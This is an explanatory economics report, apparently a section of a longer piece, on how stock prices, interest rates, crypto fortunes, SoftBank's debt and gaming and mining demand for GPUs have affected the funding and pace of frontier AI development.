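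Good prospects raise both share prices and investment, so these figures don't isolate the effect of cheap capital. Baker and colleagues therefore also looked at share returns over the next three years, since overpriced shares should do badly later. The link between high investment and poor later returns was strongest at the dependent companies, as we would expect if overpricing had helped them invest. But later returns are a very noisy measure of overpricing.

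*Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found similar evidence on research and development (R&D) spending at American high-tech companies around the R&D boom of the 1990s. Cash flow and share sales had significant effects on R&D at young companies but not at mature ones. The effects on young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom. This is the closest historical parallel to frontier labs, and it supports the claim much more strongly than the average effects across all companies do.

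Shares and loans may also pay for different things. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that across 32 countries, better access to the stock market raised R&D but mattered little for investment in buildings and equipment. More developed credit markets modestly raised that investment, but not R&D. The same AI chips can be equipment for the cloud company that buys them and a research cost for the lab that rents them to train a model. If the pattern holds in AI, a fall in share prices would hurt the labs most directly, while tighter credit would mostly hurt the companies building for them.

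Microsoft's cash flow still covered its capex in 2026, so its share price should have little effect on how much it builds. OpenAI depends heavily on outside funding, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were becoming more dependent on it by the autumn, though they could still borrow easily. None of these studies covers companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

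### Market prices as news about AI

In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had released a strong reasoning model and reported surprisingly low training costs, and investors feared that labs would need fewer chips. The model was an advance in AI capabilities, so a forecaster who used Nvidia's share price to measure AI progress would have mistaken it for a setback.

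The fall didn't take cash away from Nvidia, which wasn't selling shares to fund itself. Its largest customers kept buying. About a week later, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capex in 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024. The largest builders were still paying for most of their capex with their own money when the shares fell, so Baker and his coauthors would have expected little change in their spending. A long slump could affect companies that need to sell shares differently.

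Interest rates may reflect beliefs about AI too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, interest rates would be high after allowing for inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With less saving, borrowers would have to offer more. In a simple version of the theory:

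real interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Under a common assumption about how quickly the value people place on extra money falls as they get richer, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by two points. If investors came to expect growth of 5% a year instead of 2%, the real rate would rise by six percentage points. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong about it.

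This theory counts against the claim that enthusiasm about AI speeds up its progress, because widespread belief in rapid growth would make borrowing more expensive. Raising the 5% interest rate in the table to 11% would increase the yearly cost of a chip by 20% and of a building by 67%. If investors are wrong to doubt that transformative AI is close, AI companies are borrowing more cheaply than they would if everyone shared the companies' view.

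Other economists doubt that interest rates have to rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth came as new products that nobody can buy yet, people might save for them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Money would then be cheap for very safe borrowers but could be expensive for a company that has to sell shares.

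In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured the yields on US government bonds (the return a buyer gets) before and after 30 model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected general AI sooner.

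Chow and his coauthors' theory predicts the opposite if releases make people expect faster growth. For a simple version of the theory to fit this result, each release would have to have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider more ordinary explanations. AI may be enriching people who save a lot, or making the US government more likely to repay its debts.

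Their result also depends on how many days are examined. If release dates were random, a pattern as strong as theirs would appear by chance about 4% of the time with 15 trading days on either side of each release, but 13% of the time with 30. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He found no clear difference in yield changes according to how the Metaculus forecasts moved. Since open and closed models use similar technology, it is hard to explain the bond movements by AI capabilities alone.

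Even if new models move interest rates, the effect on construction is tiny. A fall of 0.1 percentage points lowers the yearly cost of a chip from 30% of its price to 29.9%. For a lab with a fixed budget, the saving buys extra compute equal to less than a day of growth in training compute. Björkegren calculates that an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's estimates, taken at face value, implied that model releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points in total. Even that fall would equal only about 12 days of growth.

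### Buying AI shares on the open market

Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may wonder whether buying shares in Nvidia or Alphabet speeds it up. On a stock exchange, the buyer's money goes to whoever sold the shares, not to the company. The purchase can still help the company a little if it pushes up the share price, because the company can then raise money more cheaply.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, studied the opposite case, in which investors sell shares in companies they consider harmful. The price has to fall until other investors are willing to hold more of those shares. How far it falls depends on how much money the sellers control, how many companies they avoid and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. Shares in large groups of companies mostly move together, so a very small drop in price is enough to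 get other investors to buy them.

Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that this raises the avoided companies' cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports that the effect is still only 0.08 points under a trade group's much higher estimate of how much these investors hold. They would need to make up more than 80% of the market to affect the cost of capital significantly. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices hardly moved when companies joined or left the index that the largest social investment fund follows.

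If AI enthusiasts ran the same campaign in reverse and lowered the cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points, the annual cost of chips would fall by about 0.015%. This would bring training compute forward by less than an hour. A reduction of 0.08 percentage points, the larger estimate, would bring it forward by about 15 hours.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen think purchases move prices far more than standard theory predicts, partly because many funds have to keep a fixed share of their money in stocks and so can't sell when prices rise. They estimate that moving $1 from bonds into stocks raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5. Berk and van Binsbergen studied investors choosing between stocks, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Someone who sells a supermarket's shares to buy Nvidia's adds no money to the stock market, and other investors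 are more willing to swap one company's shares for another's than bonds for stocks.

Suppose, generously, that the fivefold effect applies to a single AI company. Buying $10,000 of its shares would then add $50,000 to its market value. Baker and his coauthors found that the most dependent companies invest 3.3 cents more per year for each dollar of added value. At that rate, the company would invest about $1,650 more per year for as long as the price stayed higher. A company with plenty of cash would invest about $600 more. If the purchase raised the company's value by only $10,000, the increases would be $330 and $120. All of these estimates are probably too high, because part of the link between share prices and investment comes from real good news that raises both. Even $1,650 is about two billionths of what the five largest builders spend in a year.

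Berk and van Binsbergen think socially conscious investors would achieve more by buying shares and voting than by selling. A small shareholder has little chance of changing an AI company this way. At Meta, even large shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes.

Buying new shares, unlike buying existing ones, gives the company money. But the purchase changes little if someone else would have bought the same shares, which is likely when investors want more shares than the company is offering. An investment matters most to a company that can't raise enough money elsewhere. OpenAI's autumn fundraising fell short of its original target, so an extra $10,000 might have left it with nearly $10,000 more. If OpenAI spent that in the usual proportions for an AI company, about $6,000 would have gone to compute.

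## Fortunes made in rising markets as a source of AI funding

A few people and companies have gained so much in rising markets that they could fund a frontier AI lab almost alone. Several of these fortunes came from cryptocurrency in the early 2020s, and the later rise in AI shares created more. If this money paid for research that nobody else would have funded, then the prices of cryptocurrencies or Nvidia shares affected the pace of AI progress.

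People who made fortunes in rising markets may take risks that a fund would refuse. A pension fund's managers have to justify their choices to the people whose savings they manage. Someone whose crypto tokens have risen a hundredfold can put $500 million into a company with no product and not have to justify it to anyone. The contrast isn't sharp, since pension funds also grow in a boom and many rich founders invest cautiously.

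The simplest way to use such wealth is to sell some of the asset, then give away or invest the proceeds. Owners who want to keep the asset can borrow against it. A company with highly valued shares can also use them to pay staff or buy another company.

### Whether booms make funders bolder

Most new wealth stays in the assets that produced it. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated that American households spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. This estimate covers only consumer spending, and billionaires may behave differently.

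*Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship* (Hurst and Lusardi, 2004) found almost no link between wealth and starting a business among American households, except in the richest 5%.

The evidence on professional investors fits the claim better. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, found that startups first funded in hot markets were less likely to go public. But those that did were valued more highly when they went public and had more patents, as we would expect if investors back more unusual ideas in a boom. The investors studied were venture capital funds, though, which mostly invest other people's money.

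The only evidence on AI funders in particular is anecdotal, and people tell these anecdotes because of how they ended. Someone who lost a fortune on an AI lab that failed in 2022 is much less famous than someone who backed Anthropic.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic at a $3.4 billion valuation, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). ABI, an American association of bankruptcy specialists, dates the investment to 2021. Anthropic announced the full $580 million funding round in April 2022, so FTX supplied about 86% of it. Anthropic had raised $124 million the year before and had no product for sale. FTX's investment would have covered Anthropic's compute costs for all of 2023, which were $433 million.

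Bankman-Fried's fortune was an estimated $24 billion at the time, but the $500 million did not come only from his own gains. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with $8 billion missing from customers' accounts, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had used the missing money for investments such as Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. The cryptocurrency boom therefore helped Anthropic partly by bringing in deposits that Bankman-Fried could misuse.

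Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested after FTX collapsed. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for $1.34 billion to pay creditors. The stake had shrunk from 13.5% of Anthropic to about 7.8% by early 2024 because the lab kept issuing new shares, so the sale implied that Anthropic was worth about $17 billion. The same shares would be worth about $35 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic's IPO. One of the buyers was Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Anthropic received none of the proceeds, so the sale didn't fund any compute.

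If FTX had not invested in Anthropic in 2022, another investor might have. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and in October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion on top of an earlier investment. Amazon's deal came 17 months after Anthropic announced the FTX round, which is a rough estimate of the longest likely delay. The delay might have been much shorter, because venture funds might have bought the shares at a lower price, and raising money for a lab became much easier after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. But Anthropic had used FTX's money to build models before Amazon and Google made these deals, and with less money it might have had less to show them.

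Even a 17-month delay at Anthropic would have delayed the frontier by far less. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before Anthropic had released a model. Anthropic's researchers could also have gone to work for its rivals. The larger effect may have come years later, once Anthropic was one of the leading labs, but by then too many other things had happened to trace that effect to one investor.

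### Money for AI safety

Money from the same booms also funded work meant to make AI safer or to slow it down. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million on paper, more than FTX invested in Anthropic. Two years later the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

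Bankman-Fried also funded AI safety. He was a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, and many of its members worry about AI. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million by the end of June, though some of this went to other causes, such as preventing pandemics. Its staff resigned when FTX collapsed in November. That month, Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas. Much of its money came from a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of their value that year.

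Anthropic kept its money after the crash, but safety groups that were waiting for their next grant lost that funding. Charities that depend on yearly donations are more exposed to a crash than labs that have already sold their shares. Another boom has since created new donors, including Anthropic's founders, who sold some of their shares in its IPO and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

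It is hard to say whether the cryptocurrency boom sped up or slowed down AI progress overall, because the compute that FTX's money bought is much easier to measure than the effect of safety research or an open letter. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so funding it could speed up AI even when the donor hopes to slow AI down.

### Jed McCaleb's chips

Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded an organisation that bought about $500 million of Nvidia chips, Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* reported in October 2023. The organisation, Voltage Park, had 24,000 H100s and planned to rent them out cheaply. It belongs to McCaleb's charity, the Navigation Fund, which receives any profit, according to Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI*.

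McCaleb's purchase probably added almost nothing to the world's compute. Buyers faced long waits for chips, so Nvidia would probably have sold the same H100s to the next customer in the queue. But the purchase did change who could use them, because Voltage Park aimed to serve startups and research labs that needed only a few machines and couldn't sign multi-year contracts. If large labs would otherwise have had the chips, McCaleb may have very slightly slowed progress at the frontier while helping smaller users.

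### Musk, and shares used as money

When OpenAI began as a charity in December 2015, Elon Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion. Most of Musk's wealth was in shares of his companies Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In July 2019, after OpenAI had set up a company that could take investors' money, Microsoft invested $1 billion, many times what Musk had donated. His part in starting the lab is harder to replace than his money, because he helped recruit its first researchers, and without them Microsoft might have had no lab to invest in.

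Musk founded a rival lab, xAI, in 2023. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, largely from outside investors, so his reputation may have mattered more than his own money. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI by exchanging shares, which gave the lab the backing of a company that investors valued for its rockets and satellites. In June SpaceX held what was then the largest IPO on record, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). By October it was seeking another $40 billion in loans secured on chips, Hindustan Times reported.

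Without Musk, some of xAI's investors would probably have put their money into other labs, and other companies would have bought the chips. Anthropic, one of those labs, now uses many of the chips anyway because it rents xAI's first large data centre.

Labs also pay staff in shares. If OpenAI had paid its staff cash instead of $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss would have been about a quarter larger. At the rental prices of early 2026, $2.6 billion would rent about 125,000 H100-equivalents for a year. The cash saved could be more or less than $2.6 billion, because employees who expect the shares to rise may accept them in place of a larger cash salary, while others would settle for less in cash. A rising share price can also lead staff to leave by making them rich enough to retire or start a competitor.

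### SoftBank's borrowing for OpenAI

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company led by Masayoshi Son, has put far more into AI than any cryptocurrency founder. It first invested $500 million in OpenAI in September 2024, then added $30 billion in 2025, most of it on 26 December, and another $30 billion in 2026. These and other purchases brought its total to $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

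Some AI funding came from selling shares that had risen in value. SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to put part of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold much of its stake in the phone company T-Mobile and borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*.

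In 2026 SoftBank relied mainly on debt to fund its investments in OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) set out three payments of $10 billion, in April, July and October, to be funded at first with loans. On the day the July payment was due, SoftBank took out a temporary loan to cover it. It had repaid that loan by mid-September, partly by borrowing elsewhere.

SoftBank aims to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of what it owns in normal times. Under such a rule, a company can borrow more when share prices rise. Suppose a company has $100 billion of holdings and $25 billion of debt, and its holdings rise to $130 billion. It can now borrow $10 billion to buy more shares, which gives it $140 billion of holdings and $35 billion of debt, again a ratio of 25%. If its holdings then fell by $30 billion, it would have to sell $10 billion of them, probably at low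 prices, and repay debt to get back to 25%.

SoftBank's ratio was 15.9% at the end of September, so its holdings could have lost about 36% of their value before it reached 25%. Those holdings include a stake in OpenAI that had cost SoftBank $54.6 billion by then and that it valued at $99.6 billion. A higher valuation for OpenAI therefore helps SoftBank borrow more to invest in it.

In the three months to September, SoftBank raised a record $56.5 billion. About $16.6 billion came from borrowing against its investments or from contracts that paid cash upfront and will be settled later in Intel shares. A further $10 billion loan requires SoftBank to post cash or repay early if OpenAI's shares fall sharply. Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake* says the stake secures this loan, but Observer says SoftBank hasn't pledged the shares. The other $30 billion or so,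 more than half the total, came from ordinary bonds and bank loans, for which lenders relied on the company as a whole rather than on particular investments.

The October payment came from $11.1 billion of bonds sold in September at interest rates of nearly 10%, so the OpenAI shares would have to gain nearly 10% a year to cover the interest. On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, one of these bonds fell to about 91% of its face value, according to *SoftBank Anleihe 2032*.

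OpenAI could probably have replaced at least some of SoftBank's money. Other investors put $11 billion into the 2025 round and wanted to buy more than was available, according to RTTNews. *SoftBank вложил в OpenAI последний транш в 10 миллиардов 1 октября* (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion to the 2026 round. SoftBank's $30 billion was about a quarter of that round.

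Although OpenAI was struggling to raise new money that autumn, many of the investors who hesitated would probably have replaced SoftBank in the October payment if offered the same price. SoftBank's price was fixed in February, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new investment. The investors who hesitated in the autumn faced a valuation of $1.25 trillion or more.

If OpenAI would have spent 60% of the $30 billion on compute, losing it all without replacement would have cut about $18 billion from the $50 billion the lab was due to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year, so the cut would have set the lab back about five months. Losing only the October payment would have set it back about six weeks. Both delays are upper limits for OpenAI alone, and its rivals could have rented some of the machines it gave up.

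### From one lab to an industry

| Investment | Amount | Share of the recipient's round | Compared with the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX in Anthropic, 2021–22 | $500 million | 86% | 0.5% of private investment in AI companies in 2021 |
| McCaleb's chips, 2023 | $500 million | not a funding round | 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales that year |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion | 25% | 4% of the five hyperscalers' capex, at the pace of the first nine months |

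The first two comparisons use the $93.5 billion of private investment that Stanford University's AI Index counted in 2021 and the $47.5 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the year to January 2024. Because these measures differ, the percentages in the last column are only a rough guide. SoftBank's share of the industry's money was larger than FTX's, so speculative wealth hasn't become irrelevant as the industry has grown. But to reach 4%, SoftBank needed dozens of lenders and nearly every form of borrowing available to a large company.

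A single founder's fortune now buys much less influence. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have used up FTX's $500 million on compute and infrastructure in less than five days. Bankman-Fried's entire estimated fortune of $24 billion would have paid for about 12 days of the hyperscalers' capex. A patron with a few hundred million dollars could still fund a new lab with an unusual idea for years if the idea didn't need frontier-scale compute.

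## Chip demand from games and cryptocurrency mining

For most of the 2010s, Nvidia's main customers bought its graphics processing units (GPUs) to play video games or, from about 2017, to mine cryptocurrency. Some forecasters think these purchases sped up AI progress, but the purchases could also have slowed it.

Orders from gamers and cryptocurrency miners mostly raise chip prices at first, because a GPU takes about three months to make and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to AI Impacts (2023), a project that collects evidence for AI forecasting. Over time, gamers and miners also help cover fixed costs, such as chip design, which don't depend on how many chips a company sells. Suppose a design costs $1 billion and AI researchers want 500,000 chips. On their own, they would pay $2,000 per chip towards the design. If gamers buy another 9.5 million chips based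 on the same design, that falls to $100 per chip.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how long the demand lasts. Gamers have bought graphics cards every year for decades, so Nvidia could plan for their demand. Mining booms have lasted a year or two, which is too short to justify building a factory.

### Gaming cards and early neural networks

A computer running a game has to work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. GPUs do this quickly because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, need the same kind of arithmetic. Researchers who wanted to use GPUs for other calculations at first had to write them as if they were drawing pictures. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for any calculation, and made it work on cheap gaming cards as well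 as professional ones.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used CUDA in 2012 to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. They trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which had launched at about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet failed to include the right answer in its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

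Researchers could have trained large networks without gaming cards, but it would have cost much more, too much for a small university group. In 2012, Google trained a network with about a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 computers. A year later, a team at Stanford trained one of similar size using GPUs in three computers.

Games therefore probably brought AI progress forward by making it cheap to test an unfashionable idea, though the size of the effect is a guess. Without games, AI researchers would still have got fast parallel chips eventually, plausibly a few years later, because scientists who simulate weather or molecules also wanted them. Spending on games paid for only part of the factories, since TSMC's largest business in the 2010s was smartphone chips.

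In a published letter (NVIDIA, 2018), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, credited "the massive growth of the gaming market" with funding the GPU's development. Nvidia's accounts support this claim. The table uses figures from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2018 Results*, Smith's *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings* (2020), later company filings, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia reports a truly astonishing $193.7 billion in annual data center revenue*.

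| Period | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Gaming revenue per dollar of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to January 2017 | $1.35 billion | $0.30 billion | $4.55 |
| Quarter to January 2018 | $1.74 billion | $0.61 billion | $2.87 |
| Quarter to July 2020 | $1.65 billion | $1.75 billion | $0.94 |
| Year to January 2023 | $9.07 billion | $15.01 billion | $0.60 |
| Year to January 2026 | $16 billion | $193.7 billion | $0.08 |

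Gaming brought in about 60% of Nvidia's revenue at the start of 2018. Data-centre revenue first overtook gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2020, but only because Nvidia had just bought Mellanox, whose networking equipment made up more than 30% of the data-centre figure. Gaming revenue also includes some purchases for AI, perhaps as much as 10% according to 2017 analyst estimates cited by AI Impacts.

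Gaming made up about 7% of the $215.9 billion of revenue that NVIDIA (2026) reported for its latest full year, so gamers now pay for very little of its chip design work. AI demand now also makes it harder to supply gamers. According to TechRepublic's *The $120 Billion AI Machine*, Nvidia expected in February 2026 that supply constraints would limit its gaming business for much of the year. Memory chips were reportedly in short supply.

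### What miners did to card prices

Until 2022, computers that maintained the records of the cryptocurrency Ethereum competed to solve puzzles for new coins, called ether. GPUs were the best machines for this work, known as mining. (Bitcoin miners had largely moved by then to specialised chips, which are useless for AI.) When the price of ether rose, mining became more profitable and miners bought more GPUs.

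Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022). *Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales* (Peddie, 2018) estimated that miners bought about 2.23 million graphics cards in 2017, and shop prices rose to as much as double the list price. Nvidia said it had earned about $150 million from miners in one quarter that year (Morris, 2017, *Why Bitcoin is Boosting Graphics Card Sales and Not Their Manufacturers' Stocks*).

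The $150 million probably understates miners' importance. The SEC found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors that miners were also a significant factor in the growth of its gaming sales. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Even Nvidia couldn't track which gaming cards went to miners, which is why outside estimates vary so much.

A larger boom began in late 2020. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks graphics-card sales, estimated that miners and speculators bought 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or about 700,000 cards worth $500 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). However, manufacturers shipped about 49 million desktop cards in 2021, or 12 million a quarter, and 700,000 is only about 6% of that quarterly average, so the 25% may describe only the more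 powerful cards.

The consultancy Bitpro's estimate was much higher. It estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. At the average 2021 price of $1,056, that would buy 14.2 million cards, or about 19% of desktop cards shipped over the period and 10% of all graphics processors, including those in laptops. If miners had bought cards at Peddie's rate for six quarters, they would have spent only $3 billion. Peddie's figure is lower partly because his method counts only large mining operations, not people who mined at home.

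Hashrate Index (2022), a mining-industry publication, valued the GPUs that mined Ethereum at $7.19 billion and equated this to 30% of the GPU industry. That percentage is misleading because it appears to compare cards miners had accumulated over years with one year's sales.

The price rises are much better documented. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, collected resale prices for four new Nvidia gaming cards from June to September 2021. On average, buyers paid between 154% and 257% of the launch price. An RTX 3080, for example, had a list price of $699 but resold for $1,661, so a university group with $10,000 could buy 6 instead of 14.

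Wilson then tested whether card prices followed the price of ether from day to day. A card's price should rise when mining becomes more profitable if miners are its marginal buyers, but not if gamers outbid them. A 1% rise in the price of ether was associated with a rise of about 0.2% in the prices of the two cards that gave miners the most computing for their money. He found no significant link for the other two cards.

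This is good evidence that miners affected the prices of particular cards, but mining wasn't the only cause of the shortage. All four cards sold far above list price, including those whose prices didn't follow ether's. More people were playing games during the pandemic, and many kinds of chips were scarce. Changes in ether's price also explained less than 8% of the daily variation in the price of even the most responsive card, though daily changes can miss a slower effect.

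Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake, in which owners pledge coins instead of doing calculations. By then mining had become less profitable, and Hashrate Index found that prices of popular graphics cards had fallen about 60% in a year. Nvidia reported that its gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2023 was 46% lower than a year earlier.

### Whether mining paid for AI chips

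Frontier labs mostly trained their models on data-centre chips, not gaming cards, so mining could have affected the labs only if it made data-centre chips scarcer or helped pay for better ones.

Cryptocurrency mining could do little to make data-centre AI chips scarcer in the second mining boom, because miners and AI labs used chips from different factories. Samsung made the RTX 30 gaming cards that miners wanted, while TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time. But university groups and hobbyists who relied on gaming cards had to pay more, so mining probably slowed some small research projects for a year or two.

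The timing also makes it unlikely that miners' spending influenced the best AI chips of the period, because such chips take several years to design. Nvidia reported that it was already shipping its Volta chips in volume to AI customers by July 2017, and the SEC found that mining had no meaningful effect on demand for the company's GPUs before that financial year. The A100 was on sale months before the 2020 boom began. Nvidia announced its successor, the H100, in March 2022, less than a year and a half after the boom started.

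Profits from mining demand could still have paid for later chip designs. But most of the extra money from higher card prices in 2017 went to card makers, distributors and shops, according to Peddie. In 2021, Nvidia received none of the markup when scalpers resold cards, such as the extra $962 on a $699 card sold for $1,661.

Nvidia also had enough money for research without miners. If Bitpro's $15 billion figure is right and Nvidia received half of it, which is generous given the markups and the cards that its rival AMD sold, Nvidia received $7.5 billion over 18 months. Nvidia reported returning more than that, $10.44 billion, to shareholders in the year to January 2023. It could have funded every promising chip design without sales to miners, although its growing sales may have led it to set a slightly higher research budget.

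Nvidia's sales also held up when miners stopped buying its chips. Gaming revenue fell 27% in the year to January 2023, but data-centre revenue rose 41%. So it is reasonable to credit gamers with helping to fund the chips behind modern AI, but there is little evidence that miners did.

### CoreWeave and the mining cards

Miners also left behind machines, companies and buildings. After Ethereum mining ended, some mining firms hoped to rent their GPUs to AI developers. Bitpro estimated that only 5% to 15% of mining GPUs were suitable for this, according to PC Gamer's *Cryptominers hope they can find a second life*. If miners had spent $15 billion on GPUs, the suitable ones would have cost roughly $0.8 billion to $2.3 billion.

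CoreWeave made the switch from mining most successfully. According to Fortune (2024), three commodities traders started mining Ethereum on Nvidia GPUs in New Jersey and founded the company in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. After cryptocurrencies crashed in 2018, they renamed it and began renting out its GPUs. CoreWeave had AI customers before Ethereum mining ended, according to The Block. Its revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024.

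By the end of 2024 CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025). If all of them were as powerful as an H100, they made up about 4% of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly 7 million H100-equivalents at the time.

Few of those machines probably came from mining. CoreWeave had borrowed $12.9 billion against its assets, according to Fortune (2025), and it used new Nvidia chips that other cloud companies also wanted. Mining gave the founders experience running thousands of GPUs and a head start when demand for AI took off. Without CoreWeave, Nvidia would probably have sold most of the chips to someone else, so CoreWeave's origin in mining may have brought some capacity online sooner but added few chips to the world's total.

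### Power connections from Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners had no chips useful for AI, but they had land and large power connections. In March 2024, Core Scientific, one of the biggest miners, agreed to host machines for CoreWeave, and that June it signed a much larger deal (Ng, 2026, *Core Scientific to quit Bitcoin mining by year-end as AI business surges*). Core Scientific (2026) reported that it was charging customers for 395 megawatts of capacity in June 2026 and 485 megawatts by the end of September.

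Core Scientific plans to stop mining Bitcoin by the end of December. About 100 more megawatts for CoreWeave were nearly ready in November, according to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026). Two other large miners, Riot and MARA, are also moving into AI data centres.

High Bitcoin prices helped get these sites built, and a later fall in prices helped push their owners to switch them to AI. Core Scientific wrote down the value of its mining assets by $266.5 million in early 2026, partly because the prices of Bitcoin and mining machines had fallen. It also sold 3,374 bitcoin for $286.8 million in the first nine months of the year to help pay for construction and other needs, according to In Bitcoin We Trust's *A Bitcoin Miner Sold 3,374 BTC and Kept Just 32* (2026). Cryptocurrency wealth thus paid directly for some AI infrastructure, but the proceeds equaled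 only about 16% of the company's capex in the second and third quarters.

Converting a cryptocurrency mine isn't especially fast. Core Scientific took about 30 months from its first CoreWeave deal to reach 485 megawatts, while Epoch AI expects a typical one-gigawatt data centre to take about two years. Any time saved comes mainly from not having to wait for electricity.

The price of a power connection gives a rough idea of how much time the connection saves. In August Core Scientific paid $444.3 million for a company with 40 acres in Oklahoma, a substation and agreements for up to 440 megawatts, or about $1 million per megawatt. Core Scientific's existing sites bring in about $1.4 million per megawatt each year, so the price equals roughly eight months' revenue. After running costs, the purchase makes sense if it saves about a year, though some of the price was for the land and equipment.

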